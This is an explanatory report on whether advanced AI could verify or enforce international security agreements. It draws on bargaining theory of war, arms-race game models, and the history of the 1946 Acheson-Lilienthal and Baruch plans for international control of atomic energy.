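# Advanced AI as Verifier and Enforcer of Global Security Agreements

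## What a machine verifier or enforcer would do

A security agreement is a treaty or informal deal in which states limit weapons, forces or dangerous technologies, such as nuclear arms, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles. Many agreements that would benefit every party are never made, because no government can be sure that the others will keep their word. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that advanced AI could provide that assurance. In the modest version, AI systems would help inspectors find out whether a state is cheating. In the most ambitious version, a machine that no single state controls would stop the cheating itself, even if the violator resisted.

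A machine verifier is an AI system that gathers or judges evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement and reports a finding. A machine enforcer is an AI system that itself responds to a violation, by penalizing the violator or physically stopping the violation. States could easily accept one and refuse the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of what states could do with tamper-resistant mechanisms inside AI chips, separates agreements that rest on verification from agreements that add an international ruleset and enforce it. Under the first kind, states rather than devices punish violations. Each state knows that if it breaks the norms, or stops proving that it keeps them, the others will retaliate through other channels, probably by ceasing to comply themselves.

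### Four functions, and who performs them today

Upholding an agreement takes four functions: detecting a possible violation, judging whether it is one, deciding on a response, and carrying out that response. People currently perform all four under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty's members have yet to seriously discuss how AI might change this. Their 2026 Review Conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

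The agency's inspectors look for violations by visiting declared sites, auditing records of nuclear material, and leaving cameras and seals in place. Governments add what their own intelligence services collect. Instruments already do much of this work, both under the NPT and in nuclear arms control generally. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes radiation detectors that could distinguish types of missile by their neutron signatures with little disruption to the site, as well as the photographic satellites and electronic surveillance that states routinely use. Someone must still judge whether a detector's reading, taken together with the accused state's explanation, shows a violation.

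IAEA staff assess the evidence, and the agency's 35-member Board of Governors votes on whether a state has failed to comply. The governors are diplomats who take instructions from their governments, so politics enters the process at this stage at the latest. If the Board finds against a state, it reports the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which decides on a response. The Council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and it may impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing. Neither the agency nor the Council has forces of its own, so individual governments carry out the response through their customs officers, banks and navies. Arms Control Today wrote in October 2026 that the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council. The agency cannot oblige the Council to act on such a report.

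The four functions can fail separately, and fixing one may do nothing for another. Perfect detection does not save a treaty if its members are unwilling to respond to violations, and a swift and certain response makes matters worse if the evidence is poor. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) accordingly lists the design of international institutions and the enforcement of agreements as research topics separate from the technical methods for catching violations.

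### Two states, D and R

Suppose two rival states, D and R, are considering a ban on a new weapon. D is stronger today, but it is declining relative to R, and both governments expect R to overtake it in time. Neither state has the weapon yet, but engineers in both countries know roughly how to build it. Both states would be better off if neither built it than if both did, but either would gain a great deal by being the only one to have it.

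No court or police force has authority over D and R. A team could develop the weapon in buildings that look ordinary from outside, and neither government wants the other's officials walking around its laboratories.

The case is simplified, but real proposals have much the same outline. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research and cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Inspectors would check compliance with the cap by tracking AI chips. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. The agreement bans a technology rather than a weapon, but this makes little difference to its structure.

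### A ladder of delegation

Suppose D and R sign their ban, and a year later a satellite photographs new construction at a remote site in R. A machine's role in what happens next grows with each of the four functions the two states have handed over to it.

| Rung | What the machine does about the site in R | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI as an analyst's tool | Picks the construction out of thousands of images and flags it | Everything after the flag |
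| AI as inspector | Directs cameras, sensors or drones at the site and compares the results with R's declarations | Judge the evidence, choose a response, carry it out |
| AI as judge | Issues a finding on whether R has broken the ban | Choose a response and carry it out |
| AI that executes a response | Applies a penalty under rules that D and R agreed beforehand | Write the rules, and deal with whatever the penalty fails to stop |
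| AI with forces of its own | Shuts the site down, whether or not R consents | Only what the machine's design reserves for them |

The ladder ranks systems by authority, so a very capable system can be on the bottom rung. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields, as a shared simulator. It would forecast how a sanction or a blockade might play out and warn leaders of consequences they had missed, but it would not pick targets or control weapons. That makes it an analyst's tool, however capable it is. A simple lock that stops a chip from working once its owner exceeds an agreed limit has hardly any intelligence, but it ranks higher because it executes a response.

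Each higher rung requires D and R to believe more about the machine. A false alarm from an image-sorting program wastes an analyst's afternoon. A missed site is more serious, but analysts have other sources. Once the machine is the inspector, R has to believe that it will report only what is relevant to the ban, and D has to believe that R has not given it false images. A machine judge must also be impartial, giving the same verdict on the same facts whichever party is accused. R is unlikely to accept a finding against itself unless it is convinced that D would have received the same one. A government that thinks the judge is mistaken can still refuse to act on the verdict, which is a large part of why the lower rungs are tolerable.

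*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. It would confirm that the chips' owner was following agreed rules without exposing the rest of the owner's work. States could also choose to have it enforce the rules automatically. The mechanism would need an enclosure that could resist tampering by a highly motivated state, which is a severe engineering requirement because that state would have physical possession of the chips.

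Automatic enforcement also moves one of the four functions, choosing the response, to an earlier time. Under the NPT, the Security Council chooses a response after it has heard the case. The terms of a self-executing agreement take effect automatically, with no fresh decision by the parties, so the negotiators of D and R choose the response years in advance, without knowing what the violation will look like or what else will be going on in the world. They gain certainty that the response will come but lose the chance to reconsider it. A mechanism in a chip also has a narrow reach, because it can act on that chip but not on a building in R that uses no such chips.

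A machine with forces of its own would have no such limit. To close the site against R's will, it must be stronger than R at that place and time. A machine that strong could presumably overpower D as well, or soon could if D is declining. Neither state could then withdraw its trust by ignoring a report or switching off a device. This is the first step on the ladder where the parties would have no reliable way to correct the machine's errors or flaws in its goals.

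### Machines that each state binds for itself

In some proposals, D and R would each build limits into the AI systems that work for their own governments instead of sharing a common machine. *Treaty-Following AI* develops this idea for AI agents that obey their state's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could act alone by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer's AI systems should behave.

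Self-binding differs from outside enforcement when R's government orders its engineers to build the weapon anyway. An outside enforcer, which R does not control, would act against R. Under self-binding, the obstacle is R's own software, which declines to help. R's programmers made that software and may know how to change it, so D has to trust work it cannot see. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes two weaknesses in this approach. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. How countries could prove to one another that their AI systems have a stated property is also still an open technical problem. The two arrangements can overlap, for instance if D and R each bind their own systems and let a common machine verifier check the result.

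### From the singleton to the treaty enforcer

The idea of a machine above states appears in earlier philosophical work on advanced AI. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine (one whose intellect far exceeds the human) powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no central office, in the form of a moral code whose followers everywhere favour one another and so give outsiders a reason to join.

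A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions, including security, while people ran their own affairs in many different ways. Bostrom is attracted to the idea because a singleton could solve coordination problems. For example, it could end dangerous arms races, which he considers costly even when no war follows. The danger is that the singleton might be bad. When one state among many goes wrong, competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, some of its people leave, and the rest can see better-run societies to copy. None of these correctives would work under a bad singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance might last for ever, and later writers have explored this possibility for AI-run institutions in general.

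In later work on superintelligence, Bostrom applied this to treaties. He starts from two nuclear rivals who would each be better off if both disarmed, but who keep their bombs for fear that the other will cheat. Inspectors cost money, may steal secrets, and may miss a hidden arsenal. Cheaper inspection should therefore lead to more agreements, but he is unsure whether advanced technology would make inspection cheaper on balance, because it would also improve concealment and move much weapons research into computers, where satellites could detect little of it.

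Bostrom thinks the ability to detect a violation is enough for some deals, but not when the violator would gain so much that it would no longer worry about the other side withdrawing from the treaty. The weapon that D and R want to ban could well allow breakout, which means leaving or cheating on a ban fast enough to gain a decisive advantage before others respond. Bostrom's answer is an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce the treaty against its signatories. The parties might come to trust this agency if they jointly oversaw its design. He accepts that an agency able to enforce treaties on the vital security interests of rival powers would in effect be a singleton.

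This argument depends on designers knowing how to give a machine the motives they want it to have. It also concerns a world that already contains several superintelligent powers, which would be better at such design than any human team. It therefore offers little support for the idea that today's governments could build the same agency with today's methods.

Much of the recent writing is instead about treaties on AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), for example, studies what nuclear inspection can teach about checking limits on AI, where inspectors would also have to protect sensitive information and outwit well-resourced opponents. The chip mechanisms described above come from this line of work. They matter here because a device that can police a rule about AI training is an early, narrow model of a machine that polices rules between states.

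### How much of the ladder exists in 2026

Machines already do some of the work of verification. Analysts use machine-learning software to sort satellite images and review camera footage, and automatic sensors watch some sites between inspections, although people decide where to put the sensors and how to interpret their records. The United States has pledged an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. Roles with more authority have only been proposed. No arms control treaty in force lets a machine issue a binding verdict on a state, penalize it or command forces against it.

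D and R also could not currently examine a machine candidate for any of these posts as thoroughly as inspectors can examine a missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no counterpart to the neutron detector. Researchers trying to reverse-engineer neural networks into components people can understand have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

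Kreps is optimistic about what AGI could do for stability, but she calls a central AGI under United Nations control politically and technically implausible. She expects governments and companies to build separate simulation platforms that share some protocols. Participation would be voluntary, and states would keep sovereign control. In this report's terms, states would still be on the bottom rung, but with much better tools.

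## The commitment problem behind arms races and war

Proposals for machine verifiers and enforcers rest on the assumption that distrust keeps states out of agreements that would benefit them all. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when this happens, mostly by studying war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why governments fight instead of settling, when they know beforehand that war is destructive. If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, both would gain by agreeing on that result without fighting.

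A common explanation for war is that no authority stands above states to keep them from using force. Fearon accepts that this makes war possible, but argues that it doesn't explain why a government would choose war over a settlement that leaves both sides better off. He objects in the same way to the claim that war is rational whenever each side expects to gain more than it loses, because a settlement could still have given each of them more.

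### The bargaining range

Suppose the declining state D and the rising state R dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory. D would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. War would also cause D losses worth a and R losses worth b, in the same units as the prize. D can then expect p − a from fighting, and R can expect 1 − p − b. D prefers peace if its share is larger than p − a, and R prefers peace if D's share is smaller than p + b. Fearon calls the interval between these two values, where both states prefer peace, the bargaining range.

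The range is a + b wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. If D has a 0.8 chance of winning and fighting would cost each side 0.1, both prefer peace at any split that gives D between 0.7 and 0.9. A lopsided balance of power moves the range in the stronger side's favour without closing it.

This requires three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. There must be some true probability that D would win, even if the two governments disagree about it. Leaders must not enjoy gambling with their states' fortunes. The two sides must be able to divide the prize finely enough to agree on a split inside the range.

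### Why bargaining fails anyway

Fearon finds only a few explanations of war that survive this reasoning. One is that governments have private information about their armies and resolve, and can often get better terms by misrepresenting it. In 1904 Russia's leaders refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because they felt almost certain of winning a war. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians' mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia to prevent it.

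Another explanation is that some prizes are indivisible. For example, two princes cannot share the throne of Spain. Fearon doubts that this often matters, because states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. If nobody can divide the territory, war amounts to a destructive lottery that D wins with probability 0.8. D and R would both do better to draw lots at the same odds and avoid the losses of war, but the loser of the draw could still attack.

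That is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all sides but fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. It can be told apart from an information problem by asking whether D and R would settle if they could read each other's secret files. If so, the obstacle was ignorance, but if they would still fight while knowing each other's strength and intentions exactly, it was commitment.

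Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on informational explanations of war. He notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time each side usually knows the other's capabilities well. He also cites Britain's path to war in 1939. British leaders made concessions while they were unsure of Hitler's aims, and became more willing to fight as they grew more certain that satisfying him would require more than they could accept. If uncertainty alone had been the cause, learning more should have made war less likely. Powell concedes that this rests on a counterfactual judgement, since Hitler was also unsure whether Britain would fight.

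### Preventive war

The commitment problem is easiest to see when power is shifting. Suppose two states, D and R, must divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period settles the division for both periods and costs each side 0.1. D would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but 0.3 in the second.

If D attacks now, it expects 0.8 of a total prize of 2, minus 0.1 in war losses, or 1.5. R expects 0.2 of the prize, minus its own loss of 0.1, or 0.3. Because the war destroys 0.2 in total, both would prefer some deals to war. For example, if D took 0.8 in each period, it would end with 1.6 and R with 0.4.

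R cannot make that deal credible. In the second period R would win a war with probability 0.7, so fighting would be worth 0.6 to it after costs. Whatever it promised earlier, R will not accept less than 0.6 then, which leaves D at most 0.4. Even if R gives D the entire prize in the first period, D's total from peace is only 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. War gives D 1.5, so D attacks.

Even if R's leaders are sincere when they promise restraint, D attacks because it can see that R will have a reason to break the promise once R is strong enough. If D waited, there would probably be no war in the second period, because D would give way. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because of the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it fears a later invasion. An enforcer that could reliably hold R to its promise would change D's calculation.

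The speed of the shift matters. If D's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, R could insist on at most 0.4 in the second period. D could then get up to 1.6 from peace and would have no reason to attack.

Fearon's own model runs for an unlimited number of periods. Let R's chance of winning rise from p₁ to p₂, let D's cost of war be a, and let δ be the weight that governments give to the next period relative to this one. D attacks if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than a(1 − δ)². For governments that care about the future almost as much as the present, the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a small rise in R's power is enough to cause a war. This is partly because Fearon treats the cost of war as a one-time loss, which is small compared with an endless stream of benefits. Powell finds that if war instead destroys a fraction d of the prize in every later period, patient states are sure to fight once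 R's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

Fearon applies this logic to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, because a stronger Russia would have been drawn into pressing anyway. He claims only that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. A rising state can sometimes remove the danger by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation," under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

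### Striking first, and fighting over sources of power

A commitment problem can also arise without a long-term change in power, if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate later.

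Suppose D wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if R does, and war costs each side 0.1. D will strike unless peace gives it a share of at least 0.6, and R will strike unless D's share is at most 0.5. No division meets both conditions, even though many would be better for both sides than a war in which they attacked at the same time. Fearon doubts that pre-emptive war often happens in this pure form, because the great powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of workable settlements, which makes every other obstacle to agreement more dangerous.

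The last kind of commitment problem arises when the thing being bargained over is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought Leningrad's defence required them. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to extract more, and the Winter War followed. Powell analyses a later model of Fearon's in which a series of such concessions need not end in war. If each slice of land shifts the balance of power only slightly, the stronger side can take one slice at a time, and the weaker side never does better by fighting than by giving up the next one. Bargaining can fail when a single slice would shift the balance sharply, for instance because it contains a mountain pass.

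Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power cause all three problems. This is obvious in preventive war and in the mountain pass case. In the pre-emptive case, a state that does not attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than war would waste. In the two-period example, R can secure 0.3 by fighting at the start and 0.6 by fighting later, and this rise of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 that war would waste.

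A weapon that allows breakout would shift power in this way, which makes D and R's proposed ban a hard case. However, *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Arms races as two different games

Rivals often arm for years without fighting, and most of the models above leave out the expense of doing so. When Powell includes it, he finds that a state may attack even if power is not shifting, because deterring its rival forever would cost more than one war. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

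A ban on new weapons would save both sides money. Whether it can last depends on how much a government would gain by being the only one to cheat. Game theorists distinguish two cases, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, also called the stag hunt. The numbers below are D's payoffs, where higher is better. R faces the same choices and payoffs.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
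|---|---|---|
| Neither state builds the weapon | 3 | 3 |
| D alone builds it | 4 | 2 |
| Both build it | 1 | 1 |
| R alone builds it | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ in only one number. In the prisoner's dilemma, D does better by building whether R holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (1 instead of 0). R reasons the same way, so both build and end up with 1. In the assurance game, D does best by building if it expects R to build and holding back if it expects R to hold back. Both states holding back is therefore a stable outcome, but so is both building, and a government that distrusts its rival may build out of caution.

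Verification is enough to solve the assurance game, because D wants to comply as long as R does and only needs good evidence about R. In the prisoner's dilemma, D gets 4 by cheating when R complies and 3 by complying. Inspections don't change those payoffs, so D still has a reason to cheat even with good evidence that R is complying.

Verification may still help in a prisoner's dilemma if the two states deal with each other over a long period. R could threaten to resume building as soon as inspectors caught D cheating, and D might decide that a brief lead was not worth it. The threatened response would then keep D honest, and the inspectors would make that response possible. The threat would do little to deter breakout, which returns the states to the gunslingers' situation.

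Governments also don't know for certain which game their rivals are playing. A state that wants to be the only one with the weapon has an incentive to claim that it wants only mutual restraint, because it gains most when others hold back. Inspectors can find out what R has built much more easily than what R would do if it were sure of getting away with a violation.

### Is a race to superintelligence an assurance game?

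Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, over artificial superintelligence. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished, which would be a preventive war of the kind Fearon describes. A system able to defeat the world's strongest militaries would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even a controllable system would give a handful of people the means to overturn their own government.

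If governments believe all this, they should prefer mutual restraint to winning. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one state races, payoffs of 2 for the racer and 0 for the other would fit their description. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. This supports their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They also think enforcement would hardly be necessary, since the prospect of conflict might deter states enough. They add that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, whereas proposals for a machine enforcer depend on the assumption that something could.

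The low threshold comes from the chosen numbers. If racing alone were worth 11 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence in the rival would make restraint the better choice. Another illustration in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would prefer restraint only if it were more than 90% confident that China was holding back, and verification that good is much harder to achieve.

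Fearon gives a reason to doubt that the race is purely an assurance game, or stag hunt. He remarks that two states should be able to solve such a game easily by talking, and that it seems far-fetched for them to fail if coordination were the only difficulty. If two governments talk at length and keep racing, at least one of them may prefer winning to having both stop. Or each may want restraint but be unable to tell whether the other does, in which case better verification would help.

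The most detailed objection is *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each either pause or race. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how far ahead the frontrunner is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think losing control would be. Unlike many earlier models, this one allows states to regard losing control as worse than losing the race.

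The trust dilemma is one of four situations this model can produce. If governments consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause with little reassurance. If the two states are nearly level and fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, even if both expect it to end in catastrophe. In the remaining case, which the paper calls subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is far enough ahead to be cautious, and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Inspectors could catch the laggard racing, but that would not give it a reason to stop.

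Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are moving towards the conditions under which a pause is stable, because more people now take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers and opinion polls, such as one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Letters and polls are weak evidence of how a government under pressure would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory, which in their model largely determines whether verification is enough.

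## Earlier plans for an authority above states

Diplomats tried to solve the commitment problem with an outside authority long before anyone proposed using AI. They came closest in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and offered to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They call it a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly on a new weapon seriously considered giving up that monopoly.

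### An owner instead of a policeman

In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants for a plan for the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group. Its best-known scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, the group delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Most writers call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the senior official who oversaw the work.

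The consultants first considered a ban on bombs policed by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve much of the same process, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. The Acheson-Lilienthal report cites an estimate that a single uranium-separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such dreary work, and they expected foreign inspectors with special privileges to cause resentment. An agency that only inspected also couldn't keep up with the science, because inspectors can't look for a process they don't know about.

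They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations instead. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery, reactor and separation plant that could lead to a bomb. Countries would keep the safer work, such as medical research and small reactors, under licence. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. In the case of D and R, an inspector who found a laboratory in R would no longer have to work out its purpose.

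The Authority would have had almost no force of its own. The consultants thought a UN guard at its plants could be "little more than a token", so they relied on spreading the plants among countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs, and the government would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The Authority would therefore warn other states and leave them to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, later made the question of what states would do with such a warning central to the study of enforcement.

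The plan also depended on an uncertain technical assumption. The consultants expected that countries could run reactors safely if the fuel was "denatured", meaning mixed with another form of the same element so that it would still produce power but would not readily explode. They admitted that a skilled country could undo this. Other scientists criticized the idea soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that later experience has not supported it. Planners who base a treaty on tamper-proof chips, or on AI whose goals nobody can yet verify, would be taking a similar risk.

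### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan. He kept the Authority but left most mining and refining to private companies.

Baruch's main addition was punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. The treaty would fix them in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No member of the Security Council could veto them. His reason was that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which he thought left too little time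 for debate.

This comes close to a self-executing agreement, but Baruch did not say who would carry out the penalties. His speech gave the Authority no troops. Zaidi and Dafoe note that his plan allowed for an atomic attack on a violator, but in 1946 only the United States could have launched one.

### Gromyko reverses the order

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed starting with disarmament, the last step in Baruch's plan. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that June, states would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and oversee the agreement, and the veto would remain.

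Gromyko denied that he was leaving punishment to national governments alone. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. The United States could not accept his plan, because it would have had to disarm before knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb.

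On 30 December 1946, the Commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. By 1948 the United States wanted to suspend the Commission's work, and most members agreed. The Ukrainian delegate told the Security Council that the proposal was designed to wreck the UN's earlier resolutions against atomic weapons.

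The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, according to the 2026 forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

### Five explanations for the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed.

Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and ended with the surrender of American bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to give up both at once. The United States could then have withdrawn, having learned a great deal and given up little. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, complained that the Americans could go on making bombs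 during most of the transition.

American officials cared about the order just as much. When Secretary of State Byrnes left the passages on stages out of a proposal he took to Moscow in December 1945, Truman was angry and Byrnes had to put them back. The committee that forwarded the Acheson-Lilienthal report to Byrnes estimated that the first disclosures alone might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. It also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The evidence for this explanation is strong because it comes from both sides' own proposals, and either government would have been weaker for a time if it had accepted the other's sequence.

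Many American officials saw no need to bargain away a nuclear lead that they expected to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Because he based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, few people could challenge it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within about four years, which proved nearly right.

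Most historians think Baruch and his team preferred decades of American dominance without a deal to a deal that required real concessions. Like D, the United States was ahead but likely to lose its lead, though many of its leaders did not expect to lose it soon. The lead was also smaller than they thought. One military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

**Soviet secrecy.** Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would find their mines and plants and help an enemy destroy them. That fear had some basis. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet bomb, and American planners knew so little about the country that they struggled to choose targets, so a list of Soviet atomic sites would have helped them. This is the transparency-security tradeoff,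 in which an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow.

Much of the public argument was about the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded Baruch's speech were privately calling the veto clause unrealistic. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the dispute hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided, and that abolishing the veto wouldn't help if they were unwilling to fight. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and the dispute explains the public breakdown of the talks better than it explains their failure.

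Still, the Soviet position reflected a real worry about bias. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international agency to be American in practice. Without a veto, a majority friendly to Washington could have condemned the Soviet Union on the world's behalf, and Baruch had given Soviet leaders no reason to expect fair treatment.

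According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had given up hope of agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. They think the Soviet Union was doing the same. After August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

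The Soviet evidence is thinner than the American, and a diplomat's memory after four decades is weak evidence by itself. Bad faith may also have resulted partly from the other causes, since a government that expects a treaty to leave it exposed has good reason to negotiate for show. Oppenheimer, who had helped to invent the plan and had no evident interest in propaganda, had given up by 1947 and asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

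Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. They think a large change in circumstance might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who were much more afraid of an arms race. This is a reason to doubt that AI advisers could bring about such agreements merely by giving leaders better forecasts, although Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that their judgement rests on a single case.

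Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against applying the 1946 case too directly to AI. Governments controlled atomic research, whereas companies lead in AI, and inspectors can find a uranium plant more easily than a dangerous computer program. Atomic weapons add less and less to a country's security once it can strike back after any attack, but nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI. On the other hand, the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the earlier powers' interests conflicted more.

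### Plans with an army of their own

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants assumed that no international guard could hold a nuclear plant if the host country tried to seize it, but other planners tried to build a force that could.

In *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930), the Welsh politician David Davies proposed an international police force under the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN. Governments would keep only the kinds of weapons that armies had used before 1914 and give the force newer ones, such as tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. The force could then be fairly small and still defeat any one country. Davies also wanted a tribunal that could revise unjust treaties, so that the force would not have to defend every existing border for ever.

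France proposed a milder version at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1932, under which states would put their heaviest weapons at the League's disposal. Britain and the United States were unenthusiastic, and Germany left the conference and the League in 1933. Davies's design had the same sequencing problem as Baruch's, because the great powers would have had to surrender their best weapons before they knew whether the force would protect them.

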